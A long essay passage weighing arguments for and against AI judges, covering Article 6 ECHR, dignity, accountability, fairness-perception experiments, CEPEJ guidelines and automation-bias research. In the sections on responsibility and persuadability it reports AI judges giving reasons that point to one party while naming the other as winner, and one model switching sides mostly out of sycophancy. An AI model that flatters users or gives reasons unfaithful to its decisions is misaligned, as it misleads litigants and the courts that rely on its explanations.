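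The same history supports the opposite conclusion, because drafters who never considered a machine judge did not reject one. They presumably also assumed that courts would keep paper files, yet nobody reads Article 6 as requiring them. An assumption becomes a requirement only if the guarantee would fail without it. The European Court of Human Rights used this reasoning in *Golder* to derive the right of access to a court. So a lawyer who argues that Article 6 requires a human judge has to show which guarantee would fail if the judge were a machine.

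Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, goes through the guarantees one at a time. He expects AI judges to make proceedings faster and to make no difference to legal aid or public hearings. On independence he finds them no worse than people, provided that technical safeguards protect the software from interference. Independence means freedom from undue pressure, not from every influence, and education, background and prejudice "program" a human judge too. (Farooqui cites Górski for the opposite view of independence, which seems to be a misreading.)

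Górski's objection to AI judges rests on fairness, which requires a court to examine the parties' arguments and evidence properly. The national courts in *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, failed to do this when they made no effort to analyse the applicant's allegations. Górski doubts that AI can do it outside simple cases such as undisputed invoices, because evidence varies too much from case to case and some legal standards, such as how much exaggeration the law tolerates in public criticism, depend on what a society currently accepts. But he qualifies these doubts with phrases like "as matters stand". His argument supports a right to proper examination, and it supports requiring a human judge only as long as machines cannot examine cases properly.

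In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley interprets Article 6 in light of human dignity, which she takes to include protection from dehumanisation. A person before an AI judge risks not being heard, or not receiving human judgment or empathy. This argument would still apply if the software improved. It leaves open why dignity requires a human judge, so the interpretive dispute depends on the moral arguments.

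### Dignity

The dignity argument has three premises. The first is that a state must treat people in its courts as persons, not as objects to be processed. The second is that, when people's liberty or money is at stake, this requires a decision-maker who can grasp what the ruling means to them. The third is that a machine cannot grasp this, however well it imitates sympathy. If all three are true, a machine's ruling wrongs the person even when it is correct. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, relies on something like the second premise when he calls judging "an inherently human business" that requires empathy, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

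Human courts often don't give people individual attention. Research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each default judgment. A program that read the whole file and answered every point in it would arguably show the debtor more respect than an attorney with no time to consider who she is. One could reply that the attorney was at least capable of empathy, but that does little for the debtor if the attorney had no time to empathise.

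The argument that judges must be human is harder to answer when it is limited to criminal cases. A criminal sentence sets a punishment and also expresses a community's condemnation of what somebody did. Arguably only a member of that community can condemn, in which case a machine could calculate a sentence but not pass one. This argument would keep humans in charge of guilt and punishment, but it has little bearing on a disputed phone bill, where the court condemns nobody.

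### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, defend human judgment on grounds that would still hold if software improved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be exposed to decisions of the same kind. Human judges meet this condition, since the police can arrest them and another judge can sentence them. No court will sentence a machine, so they conclude that a machine should not judge, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

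Human judges often fail the role-reversal test too. A judge who rules on deportation is usually a citizen, whom the state cannot deport. A judge in a custody dispute will never again be the child, and one with a secure salary is unlikely to owe money to a payday lender. Few people believe that these judges lack legitimacy, and if they don't, role reversal is not strictly necessary for it. Defenders of the requirement can reply that judges live under the same laws as everybody else, but so do the legislators who would vote to introduce an AI judge and who might later appear before it.

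The remaining argument is that a judge who could be in the defendant's place will take the decision more seriously. That is plausible, but it is partly a claim about how people behave, which judges' records could support or undermine. The original argument, a claim about equality between citizens, does not depend on such evidence. How much weight it should have against accuracy is a political judgment. A defendant whom a human judge would wrongly imprison and a machine would free has reason to give it little weight.

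### Somebody who answers for the ruling

A third argument concerns responsibility. Whoever uses the state's power against a person owes that person reasons. These must be the reasons that actually led to the decision, and somebody must answer for bad ones, through reversal on appeal, public criticism or, in extreme cases, removal from office. A machine produces text that looks like reasons, and it loses nothing if they are bad. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports an experiment with AI judges in which a model occasionally reasoned towards one party and then named the other as the winner.

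The reasons human judges give are not necessarily more faithful to how they decided than an AI's reasons are. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, argues that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning, and attributes this to the mental processes that make complex decisions possible. Nobody could check Judge Horne's statement that the COMPAS score made no difference to Eric Loomis's sentence. With software, a court can test such a claim by changing one fact and running the case again.

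Responsibility can also lie with somebody other than the decision-maker. CEPEJ wants the state to be liable for damage caused by generative AI in the courts, and a minister can withdraw a faulty program. But compensation two years later does not give the losing party anybody who can explain or correct the ruling. The argument therefore supports human involvement, but does not establish when it is needed. A judge who rehears any case on request could be enough, but a judge's signature on a draft they had no time to check would not be.

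### Being heard

The argument from participation has the longest history in legal theory. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) traces it to the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. For Fuller, adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the affected party takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On this view, taking part means something only if the decision-maker can respond to reasons, and machines cannot. A feature in *The Nation* (2026) claims that robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing".

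The description may be right and still not establish much, because a brain may also be computing, and a litigant mostly wants a good argument to be able to change the result. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, change their answers when given new arguments. Researchers have tested whether people feel heard by a machine and whether the machine responds to the right things.

### How fair people find an AI judge

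In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia gave 1,710 Americans, sampled to resemble the US population, a short story about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and who always lost. The researchers varied at random whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could work out how each factor had affected the result. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

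Ratings for the algorithm were 0.47 points lower on average. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 and an interpretable decision by 0.31. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, gave similar results. Ratings were 0.58 points lower for the algorithm, while a hearing raised them by 0.29 and an interpretable decision by 0.30. The researchers found no reliable evidence that a hearing mattered less before a machine, which counts somewhat against the view that such a hearing is meaningless.

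They conclude that courts could offset the gap by giving people a hearing and a clear decision from an AI judge. Their estimates for the bail story imply that an AI judge with both features would score about 4.4, the same as a human judge with neither, while a human judge with both would score about 5.1. The offset works where the realistic alternative is a human who decides from the file in a few minutes, but not where it is a proper hearing before a human.

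To explain the gap in fairness ratings, Chen and colleagues asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John, and whether John had a chance to voice his arguments. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, thoroughness for 27 percent, understanding for 12 percent and voice for 2 percent. If this is right, most people are not attached to human judges as such, and the gap should shrink as they come to trust machines more. But the method assumes that nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, a strong assumption that the researchers acknowledge they cannot verify.

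Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, is more pessimistic. She draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people judge a procedure by whether they had a voice, whether they trust the authority's motives, whether it treats them as full members of society, and whether it is neutral. Field studies of real trials support this, and people who think a procedure is fair accept its result more readily even when they lose. She expects AI to damage these perceptions in ways that human judges do not. Her sources studied people with something at stake, whereas participants in the experiments of Chen and colleagues only read about John for a few minutes. Those experiments did compare humans with machines directly, but they predate the general use of chatbots, so attitudes may have moved in either direction since.

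*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested the arrangement that courts use, in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation and keeps the final say. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated decisions made this way, by a human alone or by an algorithm alone. According to a seminar announcement from NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the experiments also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Letting a human make the final decision closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones, and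 AI decisions as less fair.

This result should worry defenders of the human judge as well as reassure them. If a brief look by a judge is enough to make a procedure seem fair, a court can satisfy the public without giving anyone a better hearing. Fairness ratings can indicate that people may resist a ruling, as Sumption predicts they will when it seems to come from a machine, but the ratings are a poor measure of whether the judge considered the case.

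### How easily an AI judge changes its mind

Suttle and Lillis tested the other half of the participation argument, whether models respond to arguments in the right way. A good judge must be open to persuasion, but should not decide for whichever side has the better lawyer. They took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 model set-ups from 2025 acted as judges. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

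Because each advocate argued either side at random, a judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as the distance from an even split:

persuadability = |wins of A − wins of B| ÷ (2 × number of contests)

If A wins 75 contests out of 100, the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and a score of 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

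Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and about 90 percent of the time. If the better advocate always wins in some cases and the merits decide the rest, a win rate of 58 percent means that advocacy decided 16 cases in 100, and 70 percent means that it decided 40.

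Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the arguments, and between 11 and 58 percent of results changed. The large commercial models were at the lower end, with 11 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and, depending on how much reasoning the set-up allowed, 14 or 17 percent for GPT-5.1 and 16 or 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 58 percent came from a small model with minimal reasoning, and is worse than tossing a coin for each answer. Random variation might explain most of the changes for Gemini, since it did not always give the same answer to the same question. That explanation works less well for Claude Sonnet, which without arguments gave its usual answer at least 95 percent of the time.

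Some of this persuasion was legitimate, because the judges responded to legal content and not only to style. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case did better than the same model without one in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. But two law graduates who compared the arguments did not share the judges' low opinion of the weakest advocate. The graduates also agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected from guessing. There may be no expert consensus on argument quality for an AI judge to follow.

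In a further test, each judge first decided without arguments, then read an argument for the side it had ruled against. When the conversation did not include their earlier answer, the large commercial models changed sides in 7 to 19 percent of trials. When it did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed sides in 55 or 66 percent, depending on the set-up, while GPT-5.1 became slightly firmer. Suttle and Lillis link Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If a court let an AI judge announce a provisional ruling and then invited only the loser to reply, the procedure could favour the loser.

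Suttle told Legal Futures that one "cannot treat AI models in the legal domain as objective analysts" (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*). That seems right for the models and cases tested, but the cases were deliberately hard, and a model that wavers over them may decide a claim for an unpaid bill consistently. No human judges took part, so nobody can say whether they would have been less susceptible to a good advocate. People who pay for expensive lawyers evidently believe that advocacy sways human judges too. The models are also older than those that courts could use in late 2026, and the larger commercial models were usually harder to sway than the smaller ones. The experiment refutes the claim that machines cannot respond to arguments, but it raises the worry that they respond too much.

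Emotional appeals may be a separate weakness. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors on controversial criminal cases in which defendants made emotional statements. The jurors' early impressions persisted, and ideology or affinity with the defendant drove their decisions. Legal psychologists have found the same faults in human jurors, but the simulation left out the deliberation in which real jurors can correct one another.

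### Who changes the law

Courts develop the law as well as apply it. The argument from development is that legal rules stay acceptable because judges notice when an old rule no longer fits. Software trained on past rulings will tend to repeat them, so the law would stop developing if software decided most cases. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that AI adjudication would shift courts' values from equitable justice, which fits the ruling to the individual case, towards codified justice, which favours standard rules. They also fear that people would not understand the rulings and would gradually lose interest in the courts.

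Language models have undermined the claim that machines are unable to develop the law. A formula like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) can only apply its fixed weights, but a language model can produce an argument for a new reading of a statute when prompted. Most cases also leave the law unchanged. A state could let machines decide those cases and keep human judges on the appeal courts, although appeal judges depend on trial courts to bring them the occasional case that shows a rule is failing.

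The more lasting concern is who has the authority to change the law. A human appeal court changes a rule in a published ruling after hearing the parties, and the legislature can respond. A supplier that updates a model might change the outcome of thousands of similar cases overnight, without anyone arguing for the change or even noticing it. Freezing the model prevents this but brings back the original problem. Either way, somebody with a public mandate would have to decide when the law should change.

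### The case for letting machines decide

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined several possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, and found none of them sufficient. He also wrote, in a passage quoted by Chen and colleagues, that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". In most cases he would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and he means that right to address due process, privacy and discrimination too. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people to whom it gives a 30 percent chance of missing court do miss it.

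Calibration alone does not make a tool useful, because a tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one defendant from another. Checking calibration also requires a known outcome. Courts learn who missed a hearing, but no later event shows whether a contract term was unfair or a sentence was too long. Huq's right therefore suits predictions much better than rulings.

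Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposes in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) to judge an AI's rulings by the quality of its opinions and not by how it works inside. Experienced lawyers would compare human and machine opinions without knowing which was which, and the machine would be good enough if its opinions persuaded them at least as often. Chen and colleagues quote his standard as whether AI judges "are at least as fair as human judges", not whether they are perfect.

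A similar test now exists for short legal answers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), Stanford researchers had sixteen American law professors write 40 questions on contract law and rate the answers blind. The professors rated the AI answers higher than their colleagues' answers. That is impressive, but answering a student's question involves no witnesses or disputed facts. A persuasive opinion can also be wrong, especially about evidence the reader hasn't seen. The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, which suggests that Volokh's test would need many evaluators and a great many cases.

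Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise* (2021) with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, stresses the inconsistency of human judges. Noise is unwanted variation, as when two judges would give the same offender different sentences, or one judge would sentence differently on a Monday and a Friday. An algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same facts has no noise. This is true of the PSA but not of language models, as the swapped arguments show, so Sunstein's argument is much weaker if the court's software is a chatbot.

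Consistency can also spread mistakes. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* (Mazaraki and Honcharuk, 2025) points out that models trained on past judgments inherit the judges' biases and sometimes amplify them. A prejudiced program used nationwide harms people in every courtroom, not just one judge's. But researchers can test a program on 10,000 invented cases in an afternoon and correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with judges. Which effect is larger depends on whether researchers do this testing.

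Delay can be an argument for a machine judge even if the machine decides no better than a human. Article 6 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and a right to a human judge is worth less to someone who waits six years for one. Suppose a court receives 1,200 cases a year and its judges can decide 1,000. After ten years, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new claimant has to wait two years. If a program took over 300 average cases a year, the backlog would begin to shrink. But the program would probably take simple cases. If these need a third of the usual time, removing 300 of them frees the judges to decide only 100 others, so the backlog would still grow, at half the speed. Hiring more judges would also end the delay, but a government with a cheap program has less reason to hire them.

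### Minor cases first

Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested that machines could take over some mechanical decisions, starting with very minor ones, if people could always appeal to a human judge. Calculating interest on an undisputed debt is an obvious candidate because it requires no judgment. Most arguments for a human judge, including the argument from dignity, don't apply to decisions of this kind.

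Small cases are not always mechanical. An unpaid bill for 300 euros can involve a forged signature, and it may matter more to the debtor than a million-euro claim does to a bank. If the amount decides which cases go to a machine, a country will have two tiers of justice, with human judges for people with large sums at stake and software for everyone else. Satterthwaite warns about this problem with small claims in her UN report. It would be better to divide cases by the nature of the question, so that a case goes to a human judge as soon as somebody disputes a fact that requires judgment.

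Justice already has two tiers, because people with money hire better lawyers. One way to check whether an automatic track is second-rate would be to offer it to banks and large companies too, and see whether they choose it. If they pay to avoid it, that is a bad sign. The choice would have to be free, however, and it is not if a machine can decide the case next week and a human judge would take three years.

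### If the machine ruled better than most judges

No court has a machine that makes fewer errors than most judges, is less easily swayed by clever advocates, and gives clear reasons that match its rulings. Imagining one separates arguments about today's software from arguments about who should hold power.

| Argument for a human judge | Does it survive? | Where it would still apply |
|---|---|---|
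| Dignity as careful attention | No, the machine may give more of it | – |
| Dignity as condemnation by one's community | Yes | Criminal verdicts and sentences |
| Role reversal | Yes, if equality matters apart from results | Mainly where judges really could change places with the parties |
| An answerable person | In part | Review on request by somebody able to explain and correct the ruling |
| Being heard | Mostly not, if good arguments change the result | People who want a human listener for its own sake |
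| Development of the law | The claim about ability fails, the claim about authority stands | Appeal courts and constitutional cases |
| Two tiers of justice | It reverses | People left with human judges might have the worse tier |

The remaining arguments don't justify requiring a human judge in every case. They apply best to criminal cases and cases that change the law, and hardly at all to the many cases about unpaid bills. They could also lead to more wrongful convictions once machines are more accurate. If human judges wrongly convicted 5 defendants in 100 and the machine 2, a rule that kept humans for the sake of condemnation or equality would convict 3 more innocent people in every 100 cases. Some people will accept that for the sake of self-government, as they accept juries that may be less accurate than professional judges. People who base their case on AI's current failings don't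 have to make this choice, which may be why such arguments are so popular.

### Two paragraphs from CEPEJ

CEPEJ's guidelines mix the two kinds of argument in paragraphs 25 and 26. Paragraph 25 first says that decision-making should remain under human control. It then excludes AI from cases that require a novel interpretation of norms or an analysis of abstract legal principles, because AI lacks an intrinsic understanding of what is true or false in reality. It also advises against using generative AI for recent rules that need evolving interpretation, because a model may struggle with a rule that was not in its training data.

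The point about recent rules is the weakest. By late 2026 a court could give a model the new statute and the parliamentary debates along with the file, so the model need not have seen them in training. It might still interpret them badly, but so might a judge reading them for the first time. The point about abstract principles is hard to reconcile with professors preferring a model's answers on contract law, although constitutional principles are a tougher test than contract questions. It is not clear what a model would have to do to show intrinsic understanding. If the concern is that models still state falsehoods with confidence, that is a good reason to check their work in routine cases as much as in novel ones.

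Paragraph 26 deals with whether a law complies with the constitution or an international treaty. CEPEJ maintains that this takes a kind of interpretation, based on values, that "exceeds the current capabilities of AI". It adds that even if this changed, the matter "can only be left to human judgment", because it affects how citizens have decided to govern themselves. Advances in AI could make the first claim outdated but not the second, because even a machine that understood the constitution better than any judge would not be one of the citizens who live under it.

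One objection to this second claim is that constitutional judges are often unelected, and that citizens could decide to govern themselves with the help of a machine. If a large majority amended the constitution to create an AI court, that court would be harder to reject on CEPEJ's grounds than a program bought by a ministry. The claim also explains why people should decide whether a ban on demonstrations is constitutional, but not why a person must decide who owes 900 euros for a phone. Paragraph 25 bases its call for human control in ordinary cases on what AI cannot yet do.

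## Automation bias

A rule that a human must make the final decision protects the parties only if that person checks what the software proposes. Pilots and doctors worked with automated advice long before most judges did, and research on both groups shows that people often check it less than they should.

### Two kinds of error

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the concept of automation bias comes from aviation research, and medical researchers later adopted it. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people look at the output instead of the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes this definition and the two errors that follow from it.

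A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a judge jails a defendant because of a score that counts somebody else's conviction. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a judge grants a default judgment on a debt that is too old to sue over. Omission errors are harder to challenge because the defence can dispute a wrong score in the file, but a missing warning is not recorded there.

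Over-reliance is narrower and easier to count. It means accepting a wrong recommendation in a case that one would have judged correctly unaided.

Two reviews shaped the field. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that usually works, which researchers had mostly treated as separate subjects. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt focused on health care. They found that clinicians performed better overall with decision software in most studies, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors the software introduced.

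### What else can look like it

Unlike anchoring, automation bias depends on the source being a machine, and it can occur without a number, as with the missed deadline. A risk score can cause both at once, so researchers have to design experiments that separate them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, tries to do this. With judges, researchers could show two groups the same proposal of ten months, and tell one group that it came from a program and the other that it came from a colleague. If both groups moved towards it equally, anchoring would be enough to explain the result.

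Following a better adviser is not a bias either. If a tool is right in 90 percent of cases, a person is right in 85 percent, and nothing in the file shows which cases the tool gets wrong, the person will do best by always following the tool. Some of the rulings will be wrong, but the person could not have prevented those errors by checking.

A high rate of agreement with an AI tool does not by itself prove automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it classified as high-risk went on to reoffend. The 18 percent figure does not cover the low-risk ratings, which may be much more reliable and which officials may have been right to accept.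 The better criticism is that officials do not see this figure when they use the tool, so they cannot adjust their trust to it.

Some people make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public servants who use algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, a smaller group ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, because people who defer without noticing cannot report it.

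Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. In an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Agudo and colleagues summarise, participants followed a risk tool more readily when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one. An average rate of agreement would not show this pattern. Because the bias came from the participants' own judgment, a judge's right to depart from the score would not prevent it.

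### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

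Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A judge listening to a witness while a summary of the file appears on the screen is in that position. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure, with more reliance on automation in some studies and less in others. This may be because a person in a hurry can save time either by accepting the output or by not reading it.

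People may also defer to a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These figures don't show how many images the radiologists would have rated correctly without suggestions.

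The last mechanism is fear of blame. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score who then commits a robbery, everyone can see that the judge ignored a warning, but nobody finds out if the judge jails a defendant who would have done nothing wrong. A judge who follows a score for this reason may know that it is wrong, so this is not strictly a failure to check, and better information about the tool's errors would not prevent it.

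Accountability can also reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, cites a flight simulation in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In another simulation, crews were as prone to it as people working alone, but participants who were told about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. The result for crews is a reason to doubt that a panel of three judges would be much less prone to automation bias than a single judge, though judges have time to deliberate that pilots often lack.

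### A thousand files

Suppose a reviewer has to decide 1,000 files, and a tool recommends the correct decision in 900 of them. Working alone, the reviewer decides 765 of those 900 files correctly, and 85 of the other 100. With the tool, the reviewer decides 855 of the 900 correctly, and 50 of the other 100.

| Correct decisions | Tool right (900 files) | Tool wrong (100 files) | All 1,000 files |
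|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 765 | 85 | 850 |
| Reviewer with the tool | 855 | 50 | 905 |
| Change | +90 | −35 | +55 |
| Tool alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Accuracy rises from 85 to 90.5 percent with the tool, but in the 100 files where the tool is wrong, correct decisions fall from 85 to 50. A court that measured only overall accuracy would miss this drop and call the tool a success. The reviewer and the tool together get only five more files right than the tool would alone, because the reviewer corrects 50 of the tool's errors but departs from 45 of its correct recommendations.

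Over-reliance accounts for between 35 and 50 of the reviewer's errors on these files. The number is above 35 if the tool's mistakes prompted the reviewer to look harder at some files and get them right for the first time, because more than 35 others must then have gone from right to wrong. It cannot exceed 50, because the reviewer got only 50 of these files wrong in total.

The gain also depends on the tool's accuracy. When the tool is right, the reviewer's chance of being right rises by 10 percentage points, and when it is wrong, that chance falls by 35. If the reviewer's habits stayed the same, a tool that was right less than about 78 percent of the time would make the reviewer less accurate overall. People might trust a weaker tool less, though, if they knew it was weaker.

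Researchers can estimate over-reliance by asking people for a decision, showing them the advice and then asking again. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, did this with 26 British family doctors, who each worked through 20 simulated prescribing cases, 520 in all. The advice was wrong in 30 percent of them. The doctors' accuracy rose from 50.4 to 58.3 percent after they saw the advice. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1 percent of cases, or about 68, and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2 percent, or about 27. If all 27 of those harmful changes followed wrong advice, they affected about 17 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. The method may understate over-reliance, because people who have just committed to an answer could be more reluctant to change it.

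The alternative is to randomly assign people to work with or without the tool and compare the groups. This avoids the problem of commitment but measures only the net change. In the example, it would show the 35 but not whether the true number was closer to 50.

### A right that belongs to each person

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give a formal measure of what the average hides. For each decision,

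harm = max(0, right alone − right with the tool)

where "right" is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The result is 1 only if the person would have been right alone and wrong with the tool, and improvements in other files do not cancel it out. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) likewise separates the harm an action does from its benefit, and treats the overall gain as the difference between them. In the example, the harm is at least 35 files in 1,000.

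Straitouri and colleagues study tools that require a person to choose from a shortened list of possible answers. They assume that a shorter list never makes the person worse, as long as it includes the correct answer. Under this assumption, the tool does harm only when the person would have been right alone and the list omits the correct answer. A designer can estimate this harm in advance from decisions that people made without the tool, and set a limit on it. Using real human predictions, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Their assumption cannot be verified, but a weaker one that experiments can test still gives upper and lower bounds on the harm. A court could hardly force judges to choose from such a list without abolishing their right to depart, but it could set a similar limit on harm. If it tolerated harm in at most 1 percent of files, it would reject the tool in the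 example despite the gain in accuracy.

Whether a court should accept the trade depends partly on what the parties are entitled to. Each person has her own right of access to a judge, so a court that overlooked a debtor's valid defence cannot answer her complaint by pointing to 90 other files that it decided better. But the right guarantees a proper examination, not a correct result, and a reviewer without the tool would have got 150 files wrong. A person who did not know whether the tool would be right about her file would have good reason to want the court to use it, because her chance of a correct decision would be 90.5 percent with the tool and 85 percent without it.

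That argument assumes the tool's errors could fall on anybody. Suppose instead that the tool confuses old addresses, so the 100 files mostly belong to people who have moved house several times. Those people would have a 50 percent chance of a correct decision with the tool and 85 percent without it, and the gain to the other 900 gives them no reason to agree.

Who benefits from the errors also matters. The 90 extra correct decisions might all be valid claims that a tired reviewer would have rejected, and the 35 new mistakes might all be debtors with a good defence. An accuracy rate gives errors against either side the same weight. In criminal cases, most people think that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so 35 new wrongful convictions would be very hard to justify by 90 more correct verdicts. Accepting the new mistakes seems defensible if the errors do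 not fall mainly on an identifiable group or on one side, and if the losing party can still have somebody examine the file without the recommendation.

### Law students and default judgments

The best experiment on a real court task comes from Worledge and colleagues, whose audit of default judgments in Los Angeles found errors that human reviewers had missed. They built an assistant that reads a debt collection file and checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives a short explanation that cites passages in the file. The reviewer can click a citation to see the original page.

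The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. Half of the reviews were done with the assistant and half without, and the students did not know about the other group. Each student reviewed 12 files for up to ten minutes each. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

The assistant raised average accuracy per requirement by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent, and cut time by 25.9 percent, or about 13 seconds per requirement. The gains were largest where a student had to search many pages for one fact. Accuracy rose from 78 to 88 percent on whether the creditor had sued in time, but hardly changed on whether the creditor had asked for more money than it originally claimed, which takes little searching.

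Across the seven requirements, students with the assistant over-relied on it in a few cases, accepting a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it had judged correctly. But they rejected most of its wrong recommendations, so they were evidently not just approving whatever it suggested. On six of the requirements they were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though this difference was not statistically significant.

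The evidence on the most serious errors is thin because few files contained them. In each group, 11 reviews involved a defect that should have ruled out judgment altogether. Students with the assistant rejected the file in nine of them, and students without it in eight. The assistant made a clearer difference where the court should have reduced the amount. Students with it decided correctly in 17 of 18 reviews, compared with 11 of 18 for those without it. Students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 problems with the debtor's address, and those without it caught 13.

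The students were new to this work, whereas court attorneys have often handled hundreds of such files. The students also had up to ten minutes per file, compared with an average of about four at the court, and a checklist that the court does not normally use. With less time, unaided reviewers would probably miss more, so the assistant might help more. But reviewers who use it would also have less time to open the cited pages, and citations do not help catch errors unless reviewers check them.

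The experiment lasted four hours, which is too short for complacency to develop. After three months of mostly correct recommendations, a reviewer may check much less carefully than on the first evening. Worledge and colleagues, who built the assistant they tested, acknowledge this and plan a year-long study with the court.

### Advice before or after the judgment

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps to decide before seeing an AI's advice. They recruited 150 people in Spain, gave them three criminal cases with witness statements, and asked whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. An invented AI system gave an assessment, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case. One group saw the assessment before judging and the other saw it afterwards.

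In that last case, 66.2 percent of those who judged first gave the answer the statements supported, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. Yet only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment unchanged. Most of the others rejected it but, as is typical of anchoring, many moved only part of the way to the right answer. A court that counted only how often its judges agreed with the software would miss this effect.

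The benefit of judging first did not last. When the group that had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify it, their accuracy fell to 43.2 percent, not significantly better than the 34.2 percent of the group that had seen the assessment from the start.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence, gave a similar result. Where the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who judged after seeing it said 28. Neither figure amounts to a finding of guilt, so the wrong advice moved opinions without reversing them. Once both groups had seen the advice, however, fewer than a third of each group gave the right answer in all three cases where the advice was wrong.

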